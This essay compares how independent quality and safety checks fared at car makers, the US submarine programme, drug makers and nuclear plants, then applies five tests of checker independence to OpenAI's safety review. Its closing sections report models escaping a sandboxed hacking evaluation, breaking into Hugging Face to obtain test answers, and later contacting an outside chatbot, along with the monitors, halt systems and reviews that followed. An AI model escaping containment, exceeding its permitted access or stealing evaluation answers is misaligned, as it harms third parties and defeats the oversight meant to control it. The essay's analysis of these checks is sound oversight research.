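The managers see six hours' worth of extra output, but not what the workers gave up to produce it. They conclude that each worker had been wasting six hours a week, three times the true figure. When output falls months later, they remember that pressure worked last time and apply more. Deming's control charts could show them that the system was at fault, but only if somebody had time to keep the charts.

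Workers also hide their shortcuts. In one company that Repenning and Sterman studied, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club". Each engineer hid known faults, hoping that a colleague's faults would come out first and give everyone more time. Managers who later found out felt justified in watching the engineers more closely.

### One executive and two programmes

*Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (Repenning and Sterman, 2002) compares two programmes led by the same executive in the electronics division of an American car maker. The first aimed to shorten manufacturing time. Managers followed one product through a factory and found that it spent 18 days there and that workers were adding something to it for only 0.5 percent of that time. The pilot plant cut its production time by more than half in the first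 year. Between 1988 and 1995 the division's average fell from about 15 days to less than one, and it no longer needed two of the five factories it had planned to build.

The executive then tried to increase the output of product development by 50 percent in two years. Engineers had to learn new design software, pass a formal review at the end of each phase, and document their designs in a shared library so that others could reuse them. Their deadlines stayed the same, so they skipped the documentation, which left later projects with less to reuse. None of the engineers interviewed thought the programme had materially changed their job. Senior managers blamed the engineers' lack of discipline, and one wondered aloud whether the Japanese and Germans were more disciplined by culture or heredity.

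One person led both programmes, so a difference in leadership at the top probably doesn't explain their different results. The delay before improvement paid off is a better explanation. In manufacturing, people soon saw that the new methods worked, while development projects took so long that there were few figures on whether the programme had helped. But the study covers one division and relies mainly on interviews held after both programmes had ended, when people already knew which one had succeeded.

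Another company with similar difficulties appointed "compliance managers" whose only job was to make engineers follow its new development process. These managers were separate from the engineers, but they checked for compliance with the procedure rather than for faults in the product. If engineers were skipping steps because they had too little time, checking their paperwork more would have left them even less. An AI lab under launch pressure could make the same mistake by checking more closely that its staff complete their safety forms.

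### Getting out of the trap

A company in the trap usually has to accept worse results before it gets better ones. In 1991 the chemical maker Du Pont found that it was spending 10 to 30 percent more on maintenance than the industry's leaders, relative to the value of its plants, yet its plants were running 10 to 15 percent less of the time. Years of cost-cutting had reduced planned maintenance, and mechanics were spending their time on breakdowns. A team led by Winston Ledet, a manager, turned a model of the problem into a game in which mechanics and managers could run a plant for several simulated years in an afternoon or two.

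Maintenance costs fell by an average of 20 percent at the plants that adopted the programme by the end of 1993, but rose by 7 percent at 23 comparable plants. Plants were not chosen at random, so better managers may account for some of the difference. Job cuts across the company then limited how far the programme could spread.

British Petroleum's refinery in Lima, Ohio, adopted the game in 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30 percent in the first six months, but managers had seen this happen in the game and kept going. The average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58. One team spent two weeks and $5,000 stopping a waste of butane that had cost $1.5 million a year. The team had known about the problem, and how to fix it, for eight years. Workers at both companies had lacked time to fix such faults, and a reason to believe that managers would let them use it. Neither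 company needed more inspectors to find the faults.

### Florida Power & Light after the Deming Prize

*Implementing a Successful Quality Improvement Programme in a Service Company* (1990) records that on 18 October 1989 Florida Power & Light, the state's largest electricity company, became the first company outside Japan to win the Deming Prize. Within months the company had taken apart much of the organisation that won the prize.

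The most detailed figures come from a weak source, a blog essay by Jimmy Alyea (2012) that summarises press reports from the time. According to Alyea, the company's president credited the programme with cutting the average customer's time without power from 100 minutes in 1982 to 48 in 1989. Injuries that caused lost working time fell from more than one per 100 employees in 1985 to 0.42. Customers' complaints to the state regulator, which the company did not count itself, were at a ten-year low.

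Employees had worked long hours to win the prize. They had less than six months to meet its requirements, and formed more than 1,700 teams. Reviewers documented 800 procedures. Teams complained that the company judged their proposals on whether they had followed the correct procedure, not on whether the ideas would work. *Case Study* (Wiesendanger, 1993) opens with an office that went through all seven steps of the official problem-solving method to decide whether to move a water cooler. Staff who answered the telephone were under such pressure to be quick that they sent repair crews for problems they could have solved during the call.

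After the prize, the company cut its quality department from 85 full-time staff to six and the indicators it tracked from 41 to three. It also stopped requiring the seven steps for every problem.

James Broadhead, the chief executive, presented this as pruning. He said workers had complained of charts, reports and meetings that kept them from serving customers. The company also said it had not given up on quality. *Life after Deming* (Delsanter, 1991) describes how it looked for ways to keep improving, and quotes Broadhead's view that the prize was only a stop on a longer journey.

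Kent Sterett, who had directed the quality programme, described it as decay. He told Mathews and Katel that Broadhead had eliminated most of the quality jobs because he "wasn't too sure about this quality stuff", and that the cuts also allowed him to reduce staff. Sterett also thought Broadhead disliked a system that sent him so many recommendations from below. Both men had reason to defend their own decisions. Kolesar went further than Sterett and wrote that the company had terminated its programme.

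Alyea gives no later figures for power outages or injuries, so we can't judge whether the cuts were sensible. The complaints about procedure are specific enough to believe, and they suggest that much of the 85-person department had become a burden. Three well-chosen indicators could also be more useful than 41. But six people could hardly investigate much for a company with 14,000 employees. If some problems stopped showing up in the three indicators, the company would have had few people left whose job was to notice. The company might have done better to keep some of the 85 and have them examine failures instead of paperwork.

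### Managers or the system

Michael Beer of Harvard Business School put more of the blame on managers. In *Why total quality management programs do not persist* (2003), he attributed failure to a gap between what top managers say about TQM and what happens in the various parts of the company. The size of the gap depends on the quality of management in each part, including whether managers act consistently with the programme and allow open discussion of how it is going. Beer's remedy was an honest, company-wide conversation that produces reliable information about each unit's management, followed by changing how those managers behave or, if necessary, replacing them.

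Repenning and Sterman thought the trap catches talented and dedicated managers too. Analog supports them, because its programme nearly collapsed even though Stata was committed to it. The car maker's two programmes are less decisive, because they had the same executive at the top but different managers below, and Beer was concerned with the managers below. The explanations are also compatible. A good manager can protect improvement time when a deadline approaches, but few will do so for long if their superiors reward only output. Lima suggests that managers can learn to wait for results once they know costs will rise first.

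Beer's remedy also depends on somebody acting on what the conversation reveals. The aerospace company that Kolesar studied launched one quality initiative after another. Each faded within about a year, and managers started the next without finding out why. Another company he studied, famous for benchmarking, carried out an elaborate self-assessment, listed its significant shortcomings, and publicly promised to correct them. Years later it had dealt with few of them and claimed to have moved "beyond Total Quality". A separate quality staff could have brought the same list back every year, but without stop authority they would have had to persuade the managers who had ignored it the first time.

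## Which checking structures lasted

Some checkers have the authority to stop work or block a release, so they don't have to persuade managers. A 1978 rule bars US drug companies from selling any batch of pills that their own quality unit has rejected, and a 1963 rule bars US Navy submarines from going to sea after a major overhaul until a safety office agrees. American nuclear plants have had to employ quality staff with similar powers since 1970. Toyota has kept separate inspectors since at least 1970, in addition to the cord that workers pull to stop the line. All four arrangements have outlived most TQM programmes.

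| | Toyota car plants | Navy submarines | Drug makers | Nuclear plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Line workers, then inspectors from a quality division | Shipyard inspectors, then a navy safety office | The company's quality unit | The plant's quality staff and government resident inspectors |
| Whom they answer to | Production managers for the workers, quality managers for the inspectors | Submarine commanders, for the safety office | The company's managers | Senior plant managers; the regulator, for residents |
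| What they can stop | The line, or the release of a car | Certification to go to sea | Any ingredient, label or batch | Use of a faulty part; the regulator can close the plant |
| Who pays them | Toyota | The navy | The company | The plant's owner; the regulator, for residents |
| Who checks them | Regulators | Other navy auditors and senior officers | Government inspectors | The regulator, which has its own inspector general |

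### Toyota's separate inspectors

Toyota's workers stop the line readily, as they did at NUMMI, but Toyota never made them the only check. Its plants also have a quality division, separate from production, whose inspectors test finished cars for problems such as water leaks and faulty brakes, steering or lights. In Japan the law requires a final inspection, which the car maker carries out on the government's behalf, so Toyota could not abolish it there.

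Line workers and final inspectors catch partly different defects. A line worker can notice a loose clip before the next worker covers it with a panel, while a final inspector can find that parts which looked fine separately don't work together. They should therefore be less likely to miss the same defect than two people doing the same job.

Neither group examines the design. In 2009 and 2010 Toyota recalled millions of cars because their accelerator pedals could stick or catch on floor mats. Workers could fit such a pedal correctly and have no reason to pull the cord. An outside panel led by Rodney Slater, a former US transport secretary, reported in 2011 that Toyota had treated safety as part of quality instead of giving it separate attention. In 2014 the company paid $1.2 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had misled American customers about the faults.

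### The navy's submarine safety programme

The nuclear submarine Thresher sank during a deep dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. It had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. At its last shipyard visit, workers tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on condition that this did not delay the ship, and found 14 percent substandard. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress that at this rate more than 400 of the joints could have been faulty. Investigators never established the exact cause, but they believed at least one joint had failed and flooded the engine room.

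The US Navy created its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, within two months of losing the USS Thresher in 1963. SUBSAFE covers only whether a submarine can keep water out and return to the surface if some gets in. Other programmes cover fire, weapons and the reactor.

Three offices share authority. A programme manager is responsible for delivering the submarine and for its cost and schedule. A technical authority sets the engineering requirements and decides whether to allow exceptions. A safety and quality assurance office audits whether everyone has complied. Before sea trials, the programme manager presents the evidence to a senior official, with the other two present. Any of the three can stop the process until somebody resolves the problem.

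The official who then certifies a new submarine also runs the navy's submarine-building programmes, so final approval comes from someone with a delivery date to meet. The other offices are protected because they can withhold their agreement and have different superiors. NASA (2002) studied SUBSAFE in the months before the Columbia accident and found that the safety office reported up to the Chief of Naval Operations, while the managers of new submarines reported to an assistant secretary of the navy. The separation was less complete for submarines already in service, whose programme managers worked in the same directorate as the safety office.

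NASA considered the submarine safety office "relatively immune to budget pressures", because there would be no submarine without its certificate. But NASA's own safety offices had to advise programmes as well as check them.

SUBSAFE's auditors require signed weld forms, test results and other original records as proof that a shipyard has done a job well, and the navy will not certify the work without them. Auditors sample the records broadly, then trace the full records of at least three critical components. For a valve, they might ask who installed it, who inspected it, whether both people were qualified, and where the test data for its metal are. Navy inspectors also work permanently at private shipyards, and the auditors examine the navy's own headquarters.

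Once the navy has certified a submarine, anyone who disturbs a critical part must open a record, and somebody independent must review the record before it is closed. Boeing's removal record for the door plug had the same purpose. Both systems can fail if a worker disturbs a part without opening a record.

### How well SUBSAFE has worked

Sullivan reported that the navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. Over the next 40 years it lost one, the Scorpion, in 1968. The Scorpion had no SUBSAFE certificate, and the navy had never lost a submarine that had one.

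Comparison with the long-term average exaggerates the programme's effect, because many of the earlier losses involved primitive submarines. Between the end of the Second World War and 1963, the navy lost three submarines outside combat, including Thresher, or about one every six years. At that rate it would have lost about seven in the next 40 years. It lost one, and the difference is unlikely to be luck. But submarine design and crew training also improved, and these figures don't show how much of the difference was due to the safety programme.

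SUBSAFE decayed much as the commercial quality programmes had. In 1984 the navy ordered a review of whether people were still following the rules, and the next year it set up the present safety office as an independent organisation. Audits and a group of senior engineers found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success". Staff had begun to treat standards as goals instead of requirements. The Challenger accident in January 1986 gave the review more urgency.

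SUBSAFE had gone more than 20 years without losing a certified submarine, so this decline didn't show up in its accident record. People had to inspect the shipyards to find it. The navy now makes staff watch a film about Thresher every year and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

Staffing has been a persistent problem too. By 1998 the navy's ship engineering command was losing about 750 engineers a year. It hired 1,000 over the next few years, for a net gain of only 300. Sullivan told Congress he still worried about whether the navy could properly oversee submarine construction and maintenance.

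### Naval Reactors, a more integrated approach

Naval Reactors, the navy office responsible for submarines' nuclear reactors, follows a policy closer to OpenAI's. It makes safety part of everyone's work and prefers this to putting safety in separate groups. NASA reported that Naval Reactors had never had a reactor accident.

But Naval Reactors still has a safety organisation with an independent and equal voice in decisions about design and operation. Its field offices at shipyards belong to headquarters. Staff must pass disagreements up to senior managers, who are trained in nuclear engineering so they can understand the objections. The director serves for eight years, much longer than most military postings, and can resist a deadline without expecting to change jobs soon afterwards.

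This is the best example here of safety review working inside a development organisation. But the organisation does not have to release new products before its competitors, and it still kept a separate voice for safety.

### Quality units at drug companies

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibilities of quality control unit* (2019) requires each US drug maker to have a unit that can approve or reject every ingredient, container, label and finished product. The unit also reviews production records to make sure any errors were fully investigated, and it must approve or reject drugs that another company makes under contract. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has since extended the model to medical gases, as eCFR's *Responsibilities of quality unit* shows.

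The quality unit's staff work for the company, and in a very small firm the unit may be one person. The law is their main protection. A drug made in breach of the manufacturing rules counts as adulterated even if it has no defect, so a manager who overrules the quality unit puts the company at legal risk. The FDA can inspect the factory and read the unit's records.

The FDA also accepts much of the quality movement's argument. In its 2011 guidance on validating manufacturing processes, it told companies to build quality into a drug because testing the finished product was not enough to assure quality. Companies must still test each batch before release. A tablet factory makes a steady stream of similar products, which are the best conditions for process control, yet the FDA still requires a separate decision on whether to sell them.

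A company can have a quality unit and still bypass it. FDAnews published inspectors' findings about a firm whose written procedures did not mention the unit's power to approve and reject batches. Someone outside the unit had done every review of a batch of lidocaine cream, a local anaesthetic, approving both its manufacturing and quality records before releasing it.

### Quality staff and resident inspectors at nuclear plants

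Appendix B to Part 50 of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) regulations requires quality staff to have the authority and organisational freedom to find problems and make sure that somebody fixes them. They must also have "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations" (quoted in NRC, 2009).

Appendix B lets a plant organise its staff in different ways, provided that those responsible for quality have enough authority and can reach senior managers directly. It also bars people from inspecting their own work. An industry standard reproduced by EFCOG, a group of US Energy Department contractors, also requires that quality staff be able to hold back a faulty item until someone has dealt with the fault.

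Plant owners can't easily let these arrangements lapse. The NRC's *Regulations, Standard Review Plan, SECY Paper, and NUREG-1055 Regarding Quality Assurance* explains that they must control changes to their quality programmes and get the commission's approval before weakening their commitments. Florida Power & Light cut its central quality department after winning the Deming Prize, but it could not have made a similar cut at its nuclear plants without the commission's approval.

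Since 1978 the commission has also kept its own resident inspectors in offices at nuclear plants. They can enter almost any area immediately, and plant staff aren't allowed to warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. An inspector normally stays at one plant for no more than seven years, to avoid growing too close to the people there. Plant owners pay for much of this through fees to the commission, but they can't choose the inspectors or set their salaries. The researchers in Gujarat set up a similar arrangement by paying pollution auditors from a central fund.

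These protections failed at the Zimmer plant in Ohio during its construction. In 1981 the commission fined the owner after finding false quality records and harassment of the plant's quality inspectors. The commission stopped safety-related construction the following year, and the owners eventually converted the nearly complete plant to burn coal. Appendix B had given the inspectors organisational freedom, but the commission had to enforce it.

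The regulator can yield to pressure too. In 2002 workers at another Ohio plant, Davis-Besse, found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Resident inspectors had worked at the plant for years. The commission had wanted the plant to shut for an inspection by the end of 2001 but agreed to let it run until February. The commission's inspector general concluded that it allowed the delay largely because it wanted to limit the owner's costs, but the commission's chairman disputed this conclusion.

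### Thirty-two years of false steel tests

For 32 years, the director of metallurgy at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified tests on steel castings for submarine hulls. The foundry, which Bradken bought in 2008, was the navy's leading supplier of these castings. The Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022) says that she altered the results for more than 240 batches, about half of those the foundry made for the navy, and that the steel went into 30 submarines. The navy spent nearly $14 million and 50,000 engineering hours assessing the danger. According to Johnson (2020), in *Feds*, court documents did not allege that any part had failed.

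This happened in the supply chain of a programme built around original records. A navy auditor could have traced a casting back to its toughness test and found a certificate in good order. The Department of Energy's *Falsified Test Results for Components that have Potential Safety Implications* (2022) noted that some of the false results came from tests that destroy the sample, so a routine inspection of the casting would probably have missed the fault too.

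The laboratory had the true results all along. The Maritime Executive's *Metallurgist Pleads Guilty to Faking Tests on U.S. Nuclear-Sub Steel* (2021) reports that a new laboratory manager found two sets of books in 2017, one accurate and one for the customer. According to Johnson, the company was preparing the new manager, a metallurgist, to take over when the director retired. So a planned retirement exposed a fraud that customers and auditors had missed for three decades.

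The director told an investigator that she may have changed results because she thought it "a stupid requirement" to test the steel at minus 100 degrees Fahrenheit. If that was her reason, giving her a boss with no production targets would not have stopped her. Another laboratory might have caught her within a year or two by repeating a few of her tests, chosen without warning. If half the batches had false results and the laboratory retested five batches at random, the chance that all five had genuine results would be one in 32.

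Bradken told the navy about the discrepancies but suggested that fraud had not caused them. It later admitted that this suggestion had hindered the navy's investigation, according to the Department of Justice's *Bradken Inc. pays $10.8 million to settle False Claims Act allegations* (2020). As part of its agreement with prosecutors, the company created new posts to oversee the laboratory and installed a records system designed to prevent fraud.

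### Nissan and Daihatsu

In September 2017 Japan's transport ministry discovered that workers without the required certification were doing final inspections at Nissan's plants and signing for them with certified colleagues' stamps. Nissan recalled about 1.2 million cars for reinspection. It said it had stopped the practice, then found that some plants were still doing it and halted production for the Japanese market.

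Lawyers Nissan hired to investigate found that the practice was common by the 1990s and may have begun at one plant in 1979. Plants had too few certified inspectors for the number of cars they made. Shop-floor supervisors knew about the practice, and staff hid it from visiting auditors. The inspection sections, the company's own auditors and the ministry should all have caught it, but the inspection sections took part, and the auditors and the ministry mostly saw what the plants had prepared for them.

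Many of the uncertified workers were probably competent, and the affair did not show that Nissan's cars were dangerous. This may be why the practice lasted so long. If a rule seems to make no difference to the product, people find it easy to keep using the stamp but stop requiring the qualification it stands for.

Daihatsu, a small-car maker owned by Toyota, falsified the safety tests themselves. In April 2023, after a whistleblower came forward, the company admitted that staff had altered the door linings of cars for side-impact tests. An outside committee then found 174 irregularities in certification tests, the oldest from 1989 and most from 2014 or later. In some crash tests, staff had set off the airbags with a timer, although the cars on sale relied on a sensor. Daihatsu stopped shipping all its models in December.

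The committee mostly blamed managers, who had set very tight development schedules that left no time for a failed test. Supervisors relied on what the testers reported, and people outside the testing section had little idea what happened there. Daihatsu had specialist testers, but they worked to the developers' deadline and nobody effectively checked their work. Toyota's ownership of Daihatsu did not prevent this, and in June 2024 Toyota admitted to irregularities in certification tests of seven of its own models.

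### Five tests of independence

A safety office, quality unit or certified inspector can thus exist for decades without providing an independent check. The cases suggest five tests for whether one does.

Checkers should not report to the person who has to deliver on time. Under SUBSAFE, the programme managers and safety auditors for new submarines answer to different people. At Daihatsu, by contrast, testers had to produce a pass by the date the developers needed it.

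**Direct access to evidence.** Checkers need to see the product or the raw results, and to choose what they look at. The foundry is the clearest case, because its certificates looked perfect while the real results were kept in a separate set of books. Resident inspectors at nuclear plants can walk in unannounced, which makes it harder to stage what they see, as Nissan's plants did for inspectors.

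Some of the checking structures that lasted give checkers the authority to stop work. A drug company's quality unit can reject a batch without the consent of the managers who want to sell it. The submarine Thresher's shipyard had good evidence of bad joints, but had agreed to test only as many as it could without delaying the ship. Under present Navy rules, a safety auditor who saw those results could refuse to agree to sea trials.

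**Checkers need protected budgets and careers.** People who can stop a product can still lose their jobs or funding for doing so. The Columbia board criticised NASA for letting the shuttle programme pay its own safety staff. Nuclear plants can't cut a resident inspector's salary. Protection should also cover workers who report their own mistakes. NASA found that the navy's Portsmouth shipyard had agreed with its union not to use the findings of quality investigations to discipline workers, though it could still discipline them for concealing a mistake.

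Checkers need a way to reach someone outside the company, because everyone above them may want the same answer. At Daihatsu, a whistleblower prompted the inquiry after the company's own checks had failed to. US nuclear workers can take a concern directly to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose rules forbid employers to punish them for it. At Bradken, the company told the navy what the new laboratory manager had discovered, but played it down.

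A checker can pass each of these five tests to a greater or lesser degree, and one that passes them all can still be wrong. The commission's staff at Davis-Besse had their own employer, access to the plant and the power to shut it down, but they misjudged how urgent the inspection was. Independence also doesn't make a checker skilled. Passing only some of the tests can still be valuable, as drug companies' quality units show. They clearly have stop authority, but their budgets and their staff's careers depend on the company.

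### What survival can prove

All four long-lived arrangements build quality into the work and also have a separate check. Toyota's line workers catch faults before its inspectors see the car. SUBSAFE controls materials and welding long before its auditors arrive. Drug makers must validate their processes as well as test each batch. At nuclear plants, Appendix B covers design, purchasing and manufacturing processes as well as inspection.

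But many of the failures had the same combination. Boeing was trying to make assembly mistake-proof while its inspectors still signed for most jobs, and Nissan had both a Japanese production system and a final inspection. Looking only at arrangements that lasted would make the combination seem more reliable than it is. A fair test would count how many of the organisations that had both in, say, 1970 still have both working, but nobody seems to have done this.

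A checking arrangement can also last without working. Nissan's uncertified inspections, for example, may have continued for 38 years. Three of the four arrangements have survived partly because the people they constrain can't abolish them. The drug and nuclear rules are federal regulations, and a submarine's programme manager has no power to change SUBSAFE's requirements. Most TQM programmes, by contrast, existed only as long as a chief executive wanted them. This difference helps explain why the three arrangements have lasted, but it is little evidence of how many accidents they have prevented.

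The five tests have a related weakness, since they come from the same cases that illustrate them. They are more convincing where other evidence supports them. The Gujarat experiment, which assigned plants at random, supports paying auditors from a separate source and checking their readings. No comparable experiment has tested giving inspectors the authority to stop work or having them report to someone who isn't responsible for the schedule. The best evidence for either is the history of organisations such as NASA and the submarine navy, where many other things changed at the same time.

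## Whether AI safety review stays independent inside development teams

The five tests of an independent check are whom the checkers report to, what evidence they see, what they can stop, how safe their jobs and budgets are, and whom they can reach outside the company. OpenAI's reviewers do badly on the first because they report through an executive who also leads research. The other four became easier to judge after July 2026, when some of OpenAI's models broke into another company's computers and OpenAI had to explain why its checks had not prevented the break-in.

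### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was measuring how good its models were at hacking. In its July statement, the company said it had run the test without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, to see the most the models could do (OpenAI, 2026). It relied on an isolated environment to contain them. The models got out onto the internet, worked out that Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was a research prototype the company never intended to release.

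Hugging Face's own staff detected and stopped the intrusion. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that the models took about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, and that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised the models were its own. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on the technical report, dates the main intrusion to 11–13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own network on 19 July, halted its hacking tests, and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

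An outside company found the damage first, but this was not an escaped defect in the strict sense, because it had not passed every internal check. In late May, an internal team saw models reaching the open internet, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the evaluation continued. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts these among several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. By 5 July staff were handling part of the problem as a security incident, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The main intrusion began six days later.

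On the second criterion, access to evidence, OpenAI's staff did fairly well. They had enough information to worry, but the test went on. Marshall Space Flight Center's quality staff likewise had the figures on O-ring damage before the Challenger accident but did not stop a launch.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the models its employees were using and on its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. The monitoring did not cover every run in which a model could use tools, and the trouble came from a test outside those priority areas.

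Nobody can show that the reorganisation of OpenAI's safety teams caused the incident. The warnings in May and June came before the July merger of safety and research, and the disputed change to the Preparedness team came at the end of July, after the break-in. A change of boss in the middle of July may have distracted people, but there is no evidence that it did. The incident also doesn't show that separate inspectors would have done better, since the staff who saw the first warnings, whatever their department, needed someone to act on them.

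OpenAI did bring in three outsiders afterwards, from METR, a non-profit that assesses dangerous abilities in AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that they worked at OpenAI for six days in total. They had expected two, but OpenAI invited them back twice when the first data proved inadequate, according to a discussion under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. They write that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

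The scope restricted the investigators more than the editing did. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7–13 July. They could therefore study what the models did during the attack, but not why people had let the test continue after the warnings in May and June. OpenAI's own account of that is candid about the missed warnings, but it is the only one the public has.

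### What OpenAI has stopped since July

After the break-in, the company first stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then examined each kind of work before letting it resume. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for good results) on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer.

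Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the pause as the first time OpenAI had halted parts of AI development over safety. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It had also found signs that Astra, a forthcoming model not involved in the attack, might have reached the most dangerous level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules. Those rules already committed the company to pausing at that level.

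A second, shorter escape on 20 September led to another halt. A model in training sent questions to an outside chatbot, although it should have had no such connection. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause and added two further barriers. That month it also decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer version of the model, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

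These decisions are good evidence that leaders on the development side can stop work, even when stopping is expensive. OpenAI says the stricter security rules alone added great cost and delay to its research. Managers in a capability trap rarely accept such a loss. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is particularly persuasive because a finished model is the hardest thing for a company to hold back.

But in each of these cases the leaders agreed that the work should stop. The authority to stop work matters when leaders disagree, and none of the published cases shows a reviewer stopping work that a research executive wanted to continue. The pauses also came in the months after an embarrassing public failure. NASA stopped flying the shuttle after Challenger and again after Columbia, but let its safety organisation weaken in the years between.

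### From an alert to a halt

Since July, OpenAI has made it easier to stop a run. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. Automated detectors monitor the model as it works and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of an important security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams together. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

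Under OpenAI's rule, uncertainty is a reason to stop, which reverses the burden of proof that NASA's engineers faced over Columbia's wing. The August statement does not explain what happens if the research team is satisfied and the safety team isn't, and the answer would show how much authority the reviewers have.

The September escape tested the new system. The monitors flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at it three minutes later. According to 日本時事新聞, the job stopped two and a half hours after that. This was much faster than in July, when about a week passed. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alarm, the teams missed the deadline by roughly two hours.

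A system called Control Room now deals with part of the delay. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it stops a model's output within 35 seconds of somebody deciding to halt the job, and also if Control Room itself fails. It works on the shared computers that run the models, so researchers don't each have to write a stop function into their own programs. Shingo would have recognised this as mistake-proofing. It makes the halt less dependent on the makers, but somebody still has to decide to use it, and nobody did in May and June.

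Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed for the work it covers. A company that accepts this is taking the problem seriously. But computing power is the resource AI researchers most want more of, and in a year without incidents some of them will probably propose monitoring less. The shuttle's managers were in a similar position after four test flights.

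### Who can overrule the reviewers

The Safety Advisory Group sits above the people who respond to alarms and deals with slower questions, such as whether a model's safeguards are good enough for release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules on catastrophic risk, describes it as an internal group of leaders from across the company. The group recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership "can approve or reject these recommendations", and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions.

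The group therefore has no authority of its own to stop work, unlike a drug company's quality unit or the navy's submarine safety office. An OpenAI executive can reject the group's advice without breaking any rule. The advice may still influence the decision, because the executive has to explain a rejection to the committee.

The committee is the only body in this arrangement that can overrule management. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee would have the authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns, as quoted in thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*. The same article questioned the committee's independence, since its members also sat on the company's wider board. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had left the committee by then. Directors are further from the launch schedule than a head of research, but they usually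 learn about a model from the managers they oversee. For example, OpenAI's management briefed them during the Hugging Face investigation.

These arrangements also started too late in a model's life. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties, applies its risk process to models released outside the company and only "in some cases" to those used internally. The prototype that attacked Hugging Face was never going to be released, so the framework did not guarantee that it would go through this process.

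In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out reviews that begin earlier. It divides a model's life into research, use by the company's own staff, and public release. A model must pass a safety review of its behaviour and the safeguards around it before each move to the next stage. During research, the company relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it does not yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. Staff use is a large step because the model can then reach the internet, internal messages and OpenAI's source code. Before a public release, the company adds more tests, including some by outside testers for its most capable models.

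This closes much of the gap that the prototype exposed, but it is less reassuring about who makes the decision. According to 日本時事新聞, the Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions at each stage, but the document does not guarantee that it always will.

### Safety cases for training runs

Evidence for these reviews may eventually take the form of a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured arguments, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed in September that the company require structured safety documentation before continuing any of its most advanced reinforcement learning runs. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and expressed doubt that AI companies could soon make them as rigorous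 as those for aviation or nuclear power.

Suppose developers claim that a training run will not cause harm by reaching the internet. They might argue that the barriers will hold, that the monitors will detect a breach if they don't, and that somebody will stop the run in time. They would support each step with evidence, such as the results of simulated attacks on the barriers, the share of planted violations that the monitors caught, and response times from drills. A critic can then challenge each step separately. The September escape would count against the claims about the barriers and the timely stop, but support the claim about the monitors.

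Writing down a safety case helps even if nobody outside reads it, because it exposes assumptions that would otherwise go unstated. But the developers have to write most of it, since they know the system, and they want the run to go ahead. They could leave out an awkward result without lying. A safety case works as a check only if someone with enough time and knowledge, and no reason to hope it holds up, tries to prove it wrong.

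That reader could be a reviewer on the safety team, as long as finding a flaw doesn't harm the reviewer's career. This has been harder to assume since the events of October.

### The October dismissals

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

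The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, took the case as a warning against letting AI companies supervise themselves. He helps whistleblowers at AI companies, so he already had a view on the subject.

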